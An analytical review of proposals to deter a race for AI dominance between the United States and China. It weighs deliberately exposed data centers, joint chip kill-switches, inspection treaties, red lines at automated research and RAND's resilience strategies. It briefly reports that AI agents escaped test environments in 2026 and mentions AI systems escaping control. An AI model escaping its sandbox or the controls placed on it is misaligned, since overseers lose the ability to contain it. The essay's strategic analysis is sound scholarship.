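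An agreement could improve these figures by requiring each country to give six months' notice before any large excavation near a power supply. The rival would then know about a legitimate project before it began, and any such digging without notice would itself be a violation. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments not ready for formal limits on military AI could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency. Excavation notices could be one such measure, and they would be useful even if the two sides never agreed to a ban.

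Notice is much less useful for software. If a company announced that it was upgrading its security, its rival would learn only that it had a few months left to use its access. The announcement might even encourage the rival to attack.

The formula assumes that the leader gets no benefit from hardening until it is finished. That is roughly true of a bunker, which protects nothing until the chips are inside, but each cybersecurity improvement helps a little, so the rival's position starts getting worse immediately.

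The leader's site is also a much easier target for a rival during construction than afterward. An unfinished tunnel has few people in it and no chips, so destroying it would harm the leader much less than destroying a working data center. Whether a government would start a war over a construction site depends on whether it misreads what it sees.

The leader may also make its bid without hardening anything. The same inequality then applies, with *H* as the length of the bid. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. If the bid took 18 months, a rival that noticed after 6 months and needed 3 months to act would have 9 months to spare. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks that a recursion could take only days or weeks. If he is right, the rival could not react in time even if the site were completely exposed, and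 an agreement not to fortify would not restrain anyone once a recursion had begun. The rival would have to act on some earlier warning sign.

### Switches that both sides hold

A joint off-switch would let a rival stop a project without bombing it or keeping secret access to its software. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some kind of kill-switch, though two of the four come from MIRI.

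In the simplest version, the rival can send a command that shuts down the leader's chips, but the leader can block it by cutting the connection. A better version would use the kind of chip that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against smuggling, which stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. Here the permission would have to come from both countries, so cutting the connection would also stop the chips. Researchers have proposed related licensing systems that run in a chip's built-in software and need no constant connection.

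Such a switch would suit the proposal's purpose well. It kills nobody, it works only on the sites it covers, and the owner knows the rival can use it. The owner does not have to leave a security flaw that criminals could find. A rival might also be more willing to halt a training run for a month than to destroy a campus, which would make the threat easier to believe.

But a mild penalty also deters less. In the earlier example, if the switch only paused the work and the leader lost 10 instead of 50 from a failed bid, the switch would have to work about 91 percent of the time to discourage a bid, up from 67 percent. A switch might well be that reliable, since the rival wouldn't have to fight its way in, but only if the leader hadn't tampered with it.

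Tampering is the main difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent an owner from interfering with devices that report their location, and a switch on the same chips would have the same problem. Inspectors could watch the hardware, and if the leader threw them out, the rival would know immediately, so *D* would be 0. But if the leader needed two months to disable the switch and the rival needed three months to respond by other means, the rival would still be too late.

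A joint switch therefore needs a backup in case the leader disables it. A leader that disables the switch is as vulnerable as before if its data center will stay exposed to missiles for years, but it is no longer constrained if its chips are in a bunker. An agreement on switches would work best together with a ban on burying data centers.

A rival might also use the switch to catch up when the leader has done nothing wrong. Two countries with similar AI industries could discourage this by holding switches over each other. If the rival were a country such as Russia, with little computing capacity to lose, the leader would want limits on the switch's use, perhaps a maximum number of days per year or a requirement to give reasons to a joint commission. Each limit would make the switch less useful against a real bid.

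### Concentrating the chips under inspection

MIRI's draft treaty goes further, with a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities.

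Satellites can reliably find only clusters more than 600 times larger than one of sixteen chips, so the coalition would have to rely instead on tracking chips from the factory, checking records, monitoring power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, partly because they would keep reducing the number of chips it had to watch for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress.

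Under this plan, a rival would learn what the chips were doing without having to infer it from the building. That answers much of Arnold's objection about unreliable measures, at least for declared sites. Gathering the chips also makes them easy to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place, and they count this as a reliable last resort. But the operator will normally answer to the country where the facility stands. If that country breaks the agreement, the rival can't rely on the operator and has to be able to stop the site from outside.

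The first article of the draft agreement provides for this in general terms, committing members to a process for resolving disputes that is meant to minimize unnecessary "Protective Actions". According to Scher and colleagues, enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Such disruption would be easier against a few known sites above ground than against many dispersed ones, so MIRI's plan and an agreement not to fortify would support each other.

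Scher and colleagues concede that breakout could be fast, because the chips would still exist. Suppose a country expelled the inspectors and began a dangerous training run that took four months. Its rivals would notice the expulsion the same day, so a coalition that needed three months to respond would have a month to spare. If the countries had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models, but this means it still matters how exposed the monitored sites are to attack.

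Scher and colleagues acknowledge that few governments currently want such a treaty, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. The treaty would also stop a leader from advancing at all, which is more than it needs to offer if it only wants to show that it won't dominate its rivals.

A multi-country variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would allow some progress to continue. An international organization would run most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites and develop advanced AI there under supervision. Any group of member countries above a certain share, perhaps 30 percent, could shut the sites down remotely. The stronger countries would keep the ability to bomb the sites as a last resort, including if someone captured the organization.

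The voting rule addresses a weakness of a two-country arrangement, in which the United States and China could agree to ignore each other's projects at everyone else's expense. With 20 members and a 30 percent rule, six countries could stop a project, so a leader would need 15 on its side to protect its own. But six countries could also halt everyone's research to extract a concession. Raising the share to 50 percent would make that harder, but a leader would then need only 11 countries on its side to protect its project.

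The sites would also have to be in some country, and that country could seize them. Remote switches might not keep working for long after a seizure, which would leave the other members with only the threat of missiles. Like a rival's threat under the simpler agreement, that threat would work only if the buildings were still exposed and the members had enough time and the will to attack. The host would also hold most of the world's frontier chips in one or a few places, a much larger prize than any single country's data centers offer now.

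## Whether exposure prevents a race or invites an attack

Leaving data centers exposed works only if the rival would attack them in response to a bid for dominance and spare them otherwise. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doubt that rivals would do either, and several changes that would make one more likely would make the other less likely.

### Reasons to race anyway

In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that the threat of sabotage might not discourage anyone from pursuing superintelligence. They wrote, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that giving up AI development has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the state loses its program either way. A state that expects this may as well race and hope the sabotage fails.

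The earlier example of a bid for dominance helps to show when this is right. The leader gained 100 from a successful bid and lost 50 from a sabotaged one, and sabotage worked 80 percent of the time, so a bid lost 20 on average. The leader kept its promise because it lost nothing by doing so, and its data centers kept running. Now suppose the rival insists that the leader close its whole program, and that closing it would lose the leader 50. The leader would then race, because racing loses 20 on average and giving in loses 50.

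More generally, if restraint costs the leader an amount r, sabotage deters a bid only when its chance of success p satisfies

p > (G + r) / (G + C)

where G is the value of a successful bid and C the cost of a failed one. With p at 0.8, the leader will give up AI work worth as much as 20 before it does better to race. When r equals C, the right side is 1, and even near-certain sabotage won't deter a bid.

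So Rehman and colleagues seem right about a demand for a complete halt, but their objection is much weaker if the leader only has to keep from handing its AI research over to machines. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to especially risky projects, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a state has a reason to choose safer methods. A state that complies can then keep most of what it has.

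Their direct reply is the more modest claim that deterrence can be useful even against a state that races regardless, because milder sabotage would show it how far its rivals were prepared to go. They don't believe that a state would then press on at all costs. This is a reasonable defense of making threats but a weaker defense of choosing to be exposed, because a leader that stays exposed and races anyway gives its rival a better chance of stopping it without making its own promise more believable.

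In an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis raises the related worry that sabotage would delay a project but not end it. His example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips come in several designs and belong to several organizations, and an operator who noticed an attack could limit the damage by turning off the power. Abecassis thinks a delay is too small a penalty to deter a government that believes world dominance is at stake, so its rival would also have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous.

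Delaying the leader might be enough if it isn't far ahead. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the standoff, argued that the danger to a rival comes from the gap between the two countries, not how advanced either one is. On this view, even stealing the leader's model weights is a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. An attack that set the leader back eight months would more than cancel a six-month lead.

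But the rival would have to repeat the attack whenever the gap reopened, and it would have to act early. If a recursion made research ten times faster, a six-month head start would equal five years of ordinary progress, and an eight-month delay afterward would not make up for that. Exposure to attacks that only delay a project is therefore most useful before research speeds up.

Abecassis also gives a reason to be more optimistic. Governments are often averse to risk, and one might turn down a gamble that was favorable on average if it would probably lose a huge investment. But private companies do most AI development, so the race continues if a government does nothing. Leaders who want to hold back have to overrule their own companies, and they may fear that this would hurt their country's chances of winning.

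### Whether a rival would dare to attack

A rival that could wreck every exposed data center might still be too frightened to try. The table's first two columns give Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Their essay does not cover what deliberate exposure would change, so the last column goes beyond it.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Does AI sabotage have it? | Effect of leaving data centers exposed |
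|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | No | None |
| An attack that everyone can see coming | No | Small, since a known site can still hide its work |
| Certainty about who attacked | No | None |
| Weapons that survive to retaliate | Unclear | Little, since a rival keeps its weapons elsewhere |
| Retaliation that almost always works | Unclear | Makes sabotage more likely to work |
| Weapons that are hard to lose control of | Unclear | Lets a rival stop a runaway project if it is still on known sites |
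| Both sides understand the arrangement | No | Helps if the two governments discuss it openly |

Attribution matters less than the other factors because, as Hendrycks and Khoja noted, a leader can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Exposure clearly makes sabotage more likely to succeed, but it does very little to help a rival judge when to act, and it doesn't make the rival more willing to take the risk.

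Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is whether China would dare to attack, since the United States has warned of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe the pursuit of total dominance. They argue that rivals could treat that pursuit as an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate response. They may be right that sabotage would be justified, but a Chinese leader could agree with them and still decide not to attack.

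As a rough example, suppose the rival is certain that a bid is under way. It would lose 100 if the bid succeeded, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of preventing that, so an attack would save it an expected 80, before counting what might follow. Suppose also that it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the attack has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss from war is 50 and the rival attacks. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is 100 and it doesn't. A leader could therefore remove the restraint on itself just by persuading its rival that the risk was a little higher.

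If the rival thinks that domination would be as bad as nuclear war, its loss from a successful bid would instead be 1,000, and it would attack unless the risk of nuclear war was at least 80 percent. Much of the disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, a rival has little reason to attack. But if human-level AI threatens deterrence, countries will take large risks to preserve their ability to strike back, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Exposure is therefore most useful when a rival would be most willing to attack and mistakes would do the most harm.

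#### From hackers to nuclear weapons

Delaney reviewed the debate in December 2025. In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he lists six things that China might do to stop an American project, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers.
2. Sabotage that nobody could trace, such as paying American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
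4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid.
5. Small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse and destroy electronics across much of the country.

He thinks China would be far less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones. But he doubts that the United States could intercept every warhead meant for a high-altitude explosion, and he estimates that a few of them would set AI development back by years.

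The list suggests an argument that defenders of exposure could develop further. Burying data centers would mostly protect them against conventional missiles, and better security would keep out hackers. Neither would do much to protect the electrical grid that the sites depend on, so a desperate rival would still have the worst options. If the United States leaves its sites open to milder attacks, China can stop a bid without using nuclear weapons. This matters only if China would otherwise consider using them, which is hard to imagine unless its leaders thought their survival was at stake.

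A rival might also be ready to attack but fail to convince the leader. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* lists secret information of this kind as a cause of war, alongside the commitment problem.

The rival's ability to carry out sabotage is also secret. Suppose sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success but the leader thinks it has a 50 percent chance. The leader expects a bid to be worth 25 and goes ahead, although it is really worth −20. This mistake is more likely with cyberattacks than with missiles, because the rival has to prepare cyberattacks in secret.

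### The suspicion needed to attack

A rival will rarely be certain that a bid is under way. Let q be how likely it thinks a bid is, p the chance that sabotage works, L what the rival loses if the bid succeeds, and K what an attack costs it, including any retaliation. A rival that has to choose now attacks if

q × p × L > K

This rule and the numbers below are invented, as was the earlier example of the leader's choice. Let L be 100 and K be 20.

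| | Chance that sabotage works | Value of a bid to the leader | The rival attacks if it thinks a bid is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed sites | 80% | −20 | 25% |
| Hardened sites | 30% | +55 | 67% |

Exposure makes a bid unattractive, but it also makes the rival more willing to attack. The rival will strike exposed sites even when it thinks the leader is probably innocent.

The rival's suspicion should also depend on whether the sites are exposed. Suppose it sees a 40 percent chance that the leader would seize dominance if it could. If the sites are hardened, such a leader will make a bid, so the rival's suspicion is 40 percent. That is below the 67 percent threshold for attacking hardened sites, so the rival does nothing and any bid goes ahead unopposed. If the sites are exposed and the rival can reliably see a bid, even an ambitious leader expects to lose 20 by making one,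 so it holds back. Suspicion falls close to zero, well below the 25 percent threshold for attacking exposed sites, and the rival doesn't attack.

The proposal works in this case only because the rival can tell a bid from ordinary work. If the rival can't see what is happening inside the sites, exposure makes war more likely. The rival's decision to attack then doesn't depend on what the leader does, so an ambitious leader gains nothing by holding back and makes its bid. The rival's suspicion stays at 40 percent, which is above 25 percent, so it attacks. Six times in ten, it would destroy the data centers of a country that had kept its promise.

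Exposure can also fail if the leader values dominance much more highly. If the prize is worth 1,000, a bid for dominance from exposed sites is still worth 160 to the leader, even though sabotage works 80 percent of the time. The rival then has no reason to become less suspicious, and its threshold for attacking stays low.

#### Attacks without suspicion

The rival's wish to catch up lowers both thresholds. If destroying the sites is worth 10 to the rival whether or not there is a bid, it attacks when p × (qL + 10) is greater than K. The threshold falls from 25 to 15 percent for exposed sites and from 67 to about 57 percent for hardened ones.

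If the rival loses little by attacking, its suspicion of a bid may not matter. Suppose hidden sabotage would set it back only 5. It will then attack exposed sites even when it is certain that there is no bid, since an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 is worth 8. The leader has to increase the rival's loss from attacking by threatening to retaliate. But if the rival would lose more than 88 from retaliation, it won't attack even when it is certain of a bid, and the leader's promise is no longer credible.

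For exposure to work, a leader therefore has to threaten enough retaliation to deter attacks while it keeps its promises, but not so much that rivals would hold back if it broke them. Governments don't usually plan retaliation that way. An American president would probably threaten the harshest possible response to any attack on American soil. That would make the data centers safer, so their exposure would do less to make American promises credible.

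War would also change the calculation. Delaney observes that attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. They would already have suffered most of the losses that conflict brings. If that lowered K from 20 to 5, and the rival gained nothing from slowing the leader down, the rival would attack exposed sites at a suspicion of just over 6 percent.

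#### The value of being able to wait

The inequality assumes that the rival must attack now or never, which leaves out the best argument that exposure calms a rival. Suppose the rival sees a 40 percent chance of a bid and will know for certain in a month. Attacking now is worth 0.4 × 80 − 20, or 12. If the sites will still be exposed in a month, the rival can wait and attack only if the bid is real. That is worth 0.4 × (80 − 20), or 24, so it waits.

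Suppose the leader is hardening its sites, and sabotage a month from now will have only a 30 percent chance of working. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × (30 − 20), or 4, so the rival attacks now. A leader that starts to protect itself can therefore provoke the attack it fears, even from a rival that would have waited if it had expected the sites to stay exposed.

Waiting also makes sense only if the bid would not finish too quickly. In this example, waiting stops being the better choice once a real bid has more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding within the month. So lasting exposure gives the rival time to check its information if a bid would take a year or more, but very little time if it would take weeks.

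Repeated scares are another danger. If misleading evidence had a 5 percent chance each year of pushing the rival into attacking, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 14 percent over three years and about 40 percent over ten. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, and that reaching it faster could make relations more stable.

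Her argument is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want the standoff to delay superintelligence, which would lengthen that period. They could answer that the added time would also allow for inspections and better communication, making each year less dangerous. If the yearly chance of a mistaken attack fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, ten years at the lower rate would carry less total risk than three years at the higher one.

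### A red line at automated research

A *red line* is an act that one side has said would provoke a response. Hendrycks proposes making an intelligence recursion a red line. This would still allow ordinary commercial AI, so countries would give up little by obeying it.

Abecassis objects that the line is about the latest point at which a rival could react. If a recursion took only weeks, as he fears, a rival that waited for proof would be too late, so it would have to attack on suspicion or not at all. The line would leave more time if a recursion took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

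Abecassis finds several difficulties with the obvious remedy of drawing the line earlier. AI models improve broadly, so a new model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, by training it further or giving it better tools.

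He would prefer limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power anyone gathers in one place. Outsiders could monitor those limits much more easily, but they would hold back advanced AI altogether. The leader would then have to give up far more to comply, and the objection that Rehman and colleagues raised becomes serious again. In the earlier example, where sabotage works 80 percent of the time, the leader races as soon as it would lose more than 20 by complying. The leader may therefore have no reason to respect a line that leaves the rival enough time.

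Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. They think governments can begin with an imprecise line and clarify it through continuing talks, and that inspections would let them draw lines earlier, with more room for error. If talks failed, a government could use mild sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far. Delaney compares an imprecise line to NATO's defense of its airspace. Nobody has said exactly when a member country would shoot down a Russian drone, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would.

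The comparison with NATO airspace is more useful for deterrence than for reassurance. Russia gives up little by staying out of that airspace entirely, whereas AI companies can't stay far from automated research without giving up something they badly want.

#### Partly automated research

Events in 2026 have made the proposed line harder to use. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities.

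Neither company has crossed a line set at *fully* autonomous research. But a rival watching the Anthropic figure rise would have no obvious point at which to object. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", a familiar tactic in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

The last steps toward fully automated research would speed it up the most. Suppose AI systems did their share of the research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace. Research would go about 1.35 times as fast if AI did 26 percent of the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Real AI systems take time and make mistakes, so these are upper limits. Still, the tenfold speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues could arrive before research was fully autonomous, while people were doing a tenth of the work. The most dangerous stage, from 90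 to 99 percent, might also be the hardest to see from outside, since the buildings and the number of employees would change very little.

A line at 50 or 90 percent would be clearer on paper, but the companies produce the figures, have no duty to publish them, and could define the work however they liked. If publishing a high number might provoke an attack, a company would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

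A rival might also never become alarmed enough to act. One reader of *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay by Delaney, expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses growing slowly and out of sight. That would make a mistaken attack less likely, but leaving data centers exposed would then not restrain anyone.

### Evidence from games and formal models

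No government has openly attacked a rival's data centers to stop it from getting ahead in AI, so the evidence comes from exercises, game theory and analysts' recommendations.

Abecassis describes the mutual sabotage in his war games as stable. It slowed AI development without stopping the race or starting a war, an outcome that neither defenders nor critics of exposure emphasize. But the players knew that nobody would die, and a balance that holds for an afternoon may not hold for years.

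RAND's Day After AGI exercises each present participants with a national security crisis that is also a step toward a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads them as they work out what the crisis means. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Such exercises are good for finding out which options occur to experienced people under pressure, but much less useful for estimating how likely a government would be to attack, since that depends on fears an exercise can't reproduce.

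*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China, starting with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that both countries end up choosing sabotage.

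He then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and powerful new weapons that might follow an AI breakthrough. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can often deter cheating by threatening to punish it. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of AI to others, and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

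Root's result supports the claim that rivals would sabotage each other, but it counts against the hope that the threat alone would be enough, because in his model the sabotage takes place. Exposure would presumably make this worse by making sabotage easier, unless something discouraged unprovoked attacks.

If retaliation reduces the invented payoff for an unprovoked attack from 4 to 2, each country does better to leave the other alone, as long as it expects the same in return. If it expects an attack, it still does better to attack, since 1 is more than 0. Retaliation therefore makes peace possible but not certain, because the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

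RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the same kind of game to model the decision to race. Models of this kind take each country's payoffs as given. The case for exposure is that it changes those payoffs by making a bid less rewarding, so a model that held them fixed would not test it fairly.

#### What leaders believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would lead a state to attack to stop a rival from getting advanced AI. Its main finding, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that an attack is most likely if leaders believe human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

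In the strike inequality, decisive and lasting advantages make L larger, and fast change removes the option of waiting. These conditions are all beliefs, so a government could attack over a danger that doesn't exist. Import AI points out that advisers who teach leaders to take powerful AI seriously may also make them more willing to attack.

Leaving data centers open to attack is safest when a rival is worried enough to act on good evidence but not on rumors. A rival that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't risk a war to stop it, so exposure won't restrain the leader. A rival that believes in it completely, and values the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, will attack exposed sites once its suspicion reaches 2.5 percent, if it puts the harm to itself from attacking at 20. There is no obvious way to keep another government's fear between these extremes.

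Some American analysts already treat attacks on Chinese data centers as an option. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Stokes writes that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to human-level AI first, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centers involved, possibly before China succeeds. This is one analyst's recommendation for an extreme case, not government policy. But a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that Chinese sites needed better protection, which would make it harder for China to agree to leave them exposed.

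### Delaney's estimate and the arguments it adds

Delaney's review breaks the argument for the standoff into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, 60 percent on China then attacking American AI projects and delaying them by at least six months, and 60 percent on the United States then backing down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

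These figures are personal judgments. Adding 10 points to each would raise the result from 25 to 39 percent, and subtracting 10 from each would lower it to 15 percent. Delaney defines the second claim to mean that China actually attacks, so the 25 percent isn't the chance that exposure would prevent a race peacefully. He adds that if American leaders expected all this, they might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

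He also thinks that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay skeptical and are wrong, China might not recognize a bid, however exposed the sites were. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, and so see no need to attack. It has far fewer advanced chips, though, so it could fall behind even with the same models.

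He also describes sabotage that destroys nothing. China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim that it had. The United States would then have trouble trusting its own models with military tasks, which would make it harder to dominate other countries. Weak cybersecurity makes such a claim more believable, so this may be the best reason to leave software exposed. But a leading country that had kept its promise would have the same doubts, and would probably have to check or retrain models that nobody had tampered with.

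He thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, which favors a settlement. Politicians might still see giving in as weakness, but they could present a slowdown as their own safety measure, and China could make this easier by slowing down too. An American promise to stay exposed probably could not survive if China kept building while sabotaging American sites.

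Delaney also finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before becoming dominant that would bind it afterward. Exposed data centers would not bind it either, because although they could help a rival stop a bid for dominance, the leader could protect them once the bid succeeded.

Delaney suggests one possible exception, which is to build the promise into the AI itself. The United States could require its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Such a promise could outlast a successful bid, although Delaney doubts that the United States would agree to limit itself that much. China would also have to examine the models themselves to confirm that the rule was there and that it worked.

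## The case for protecting AI infrastructure instead

Several strategists who also fear a war over AI recommend that countries instead make their AI infrastructure hard to destroy, so that a rival gains little by attacking it. But this takes away the rival's best means of stopping a bid for dominance, so it makes sense only if such a bid is unlikely to succeed quickly or the rival has some other protection.

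### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr of RAND calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, and Washington could make this official doctrine. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use its new AI capabilities with restraint, so that nobody thought it meant to subjugate other countries. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but he sees promises as a base for further measures.

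He also wants the United States to learn as much as it can about AI progress in China and get better at tracing attacks and noticing when AI systems escape control. He wants it to keep investing in AI and in society's ability to use it, because a government that feared falling decisively behind might do something desperate.

The main proposal is to make both data centers and the rest of society more resilient. For data centers, this means hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening them, and keeping spare capacity. For the rest of society, it means stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice at working when important systems are down.

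Protecting AI infrastructure deals with the commitment problem by making trust less necessary. If China has AI nearly as good as America's, data centers that can survive an attack, and a working nuclear deterrent, it doesn't have to believe an American promise not to dominate it. But this depends on China keeping up. If the United States pulled far ahead with well-protected data centers, China would have neither a reliable promise nor a way to stop an American bid for dominance.

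The pledge not to attack also addresses a different worry, because it could make Americans feel safer about their data centers without showing the Chinese what the Americans meant to do with them.

Mazarr recommends both transparency and concealment, which are in tension. A country might be able to have some of each, as the superpowers did with missile submarines during the Cold War. Each could count the other's submarines but had great trouble finding them at sea. Similarly, the United States could let inspectors count AI chips leaving the factory without showing them where every chip went. China would then know how much computing power the United States had. But while the purpose of a missile submarine was clear, China would not know whether the hidden chips were running a chatbot or designing a missile shield.

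Mazarr bases his case on his forecast that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly. He thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and unpredictable for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps, people have to validate its discoveries and manufacture the products. He also expects developers to need new training methods, which would make progress more uneven.

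By Powell's threshold for preventive war, the rival in the earlier example does better to fight before the leader's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 percent. If the same increase comes in four steps of 10 points, with time to renegotiate after each, no step is large enough to make war the better choice. Gradual progress therefore makes war less likely, even though the rival still ends up much weaker and the leader's promises are no more credible.

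Mazarr thinks the more serious danger is a series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or an AI system that escapes control. He expected the first ones soon, and AI agents did escape from test environments in 2026. Few of these incidents would come from a great power, and bombing a rival's data centers would not prevent most of them.

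### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also at RAND, argue that an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous because each country expects whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI here means AI that can do most important tasks about as well as people. They want the United States to avoid disaster along the way and keep its options open however AI develops, but they don't propose a way to win the race or slow it down.

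Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives to rivals. They draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, such as submarines, which let the superpowers "ride out" an attack and still strike back. Because their model is the Cold War's protected missiles rather than its exposed cities, they treat vulnerability as a weakness to reduce.

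*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an unsigned blog review and a weak source, describes the plan in more detail. According to the review, the plan includes hardening, dispersal, redundancy, protection for important staff, and new agencies to watch rivals' AI and organize a response. It also says that Frelinger and Mueller reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because these could set off a catastrophic escalation.

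The countermeasures are the more original half of the strategy. If AI made submarines easier to find, for example, a country could build quieter ones or better decoys. A country that can restore its own deterrent needs a rival's promises less, which fits Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI. But some countermeasures would alarm a rival. A missile shield built to stop AI-designed weapons would also stop ordinary ones, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to prevent such shields.

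Countermeasures may also come too slowly. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that nuclear weapons only buy time to develop better ways of protecting a deterrent. It argues that a country without a comparable AI industry will not develop these protections fast enough and will eventually lose its power even if it has nuclear weapons. If that is right, Rideout offers much more to China than to Russia. An American strategy of protection would leave Russia as afraid as before and take away its chance to sabotage American sites.

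Protection has benefits even if nobody attacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition between countries as partly a marathon, in which they accumulate the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory that complex technological systems inevitably have accidents. A country that recovers quickly can therefore get more out of AI than one with slightly better models.

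Jackson is concerned with accidents, but many of the same measures, such as spare capacity and good recovery plans, would also help a country survive sabotage. A leader that stayed exposed to reassure its rival would therefore have to give up some protection against accidents.

### Hardening, secrecy and the threat of massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative that they don't endorse. The United States would harden its AI projects, make it difficult for China to tell how far along they were or where to strike, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this "of course a risky strategy" but add that it isn't obviously riskier than a standoff in which the two countries haven't agreed on red lines and steps of escalation.

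In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to attack, China would lose 100 if an American bid succeeded, and sabotage of hardened sites would work 30 percent of the time. Attacking would therefore reduce China's expected loss by at most 30, even if it was certain that a bid was under way. Threatening China with a loss of more than 30 would be enough to deter an attack, but if the sites were exposed, the threatened loss would have to be more than 80. Hardening would thus let the United States rely on a milder threat, which would be easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war over a damaged data center.

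In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a government would struggle to make credible threats against limited or deniable attacks. China would therefore have reason to use insiders and hackers, whom concrete and air defenses would not stop.

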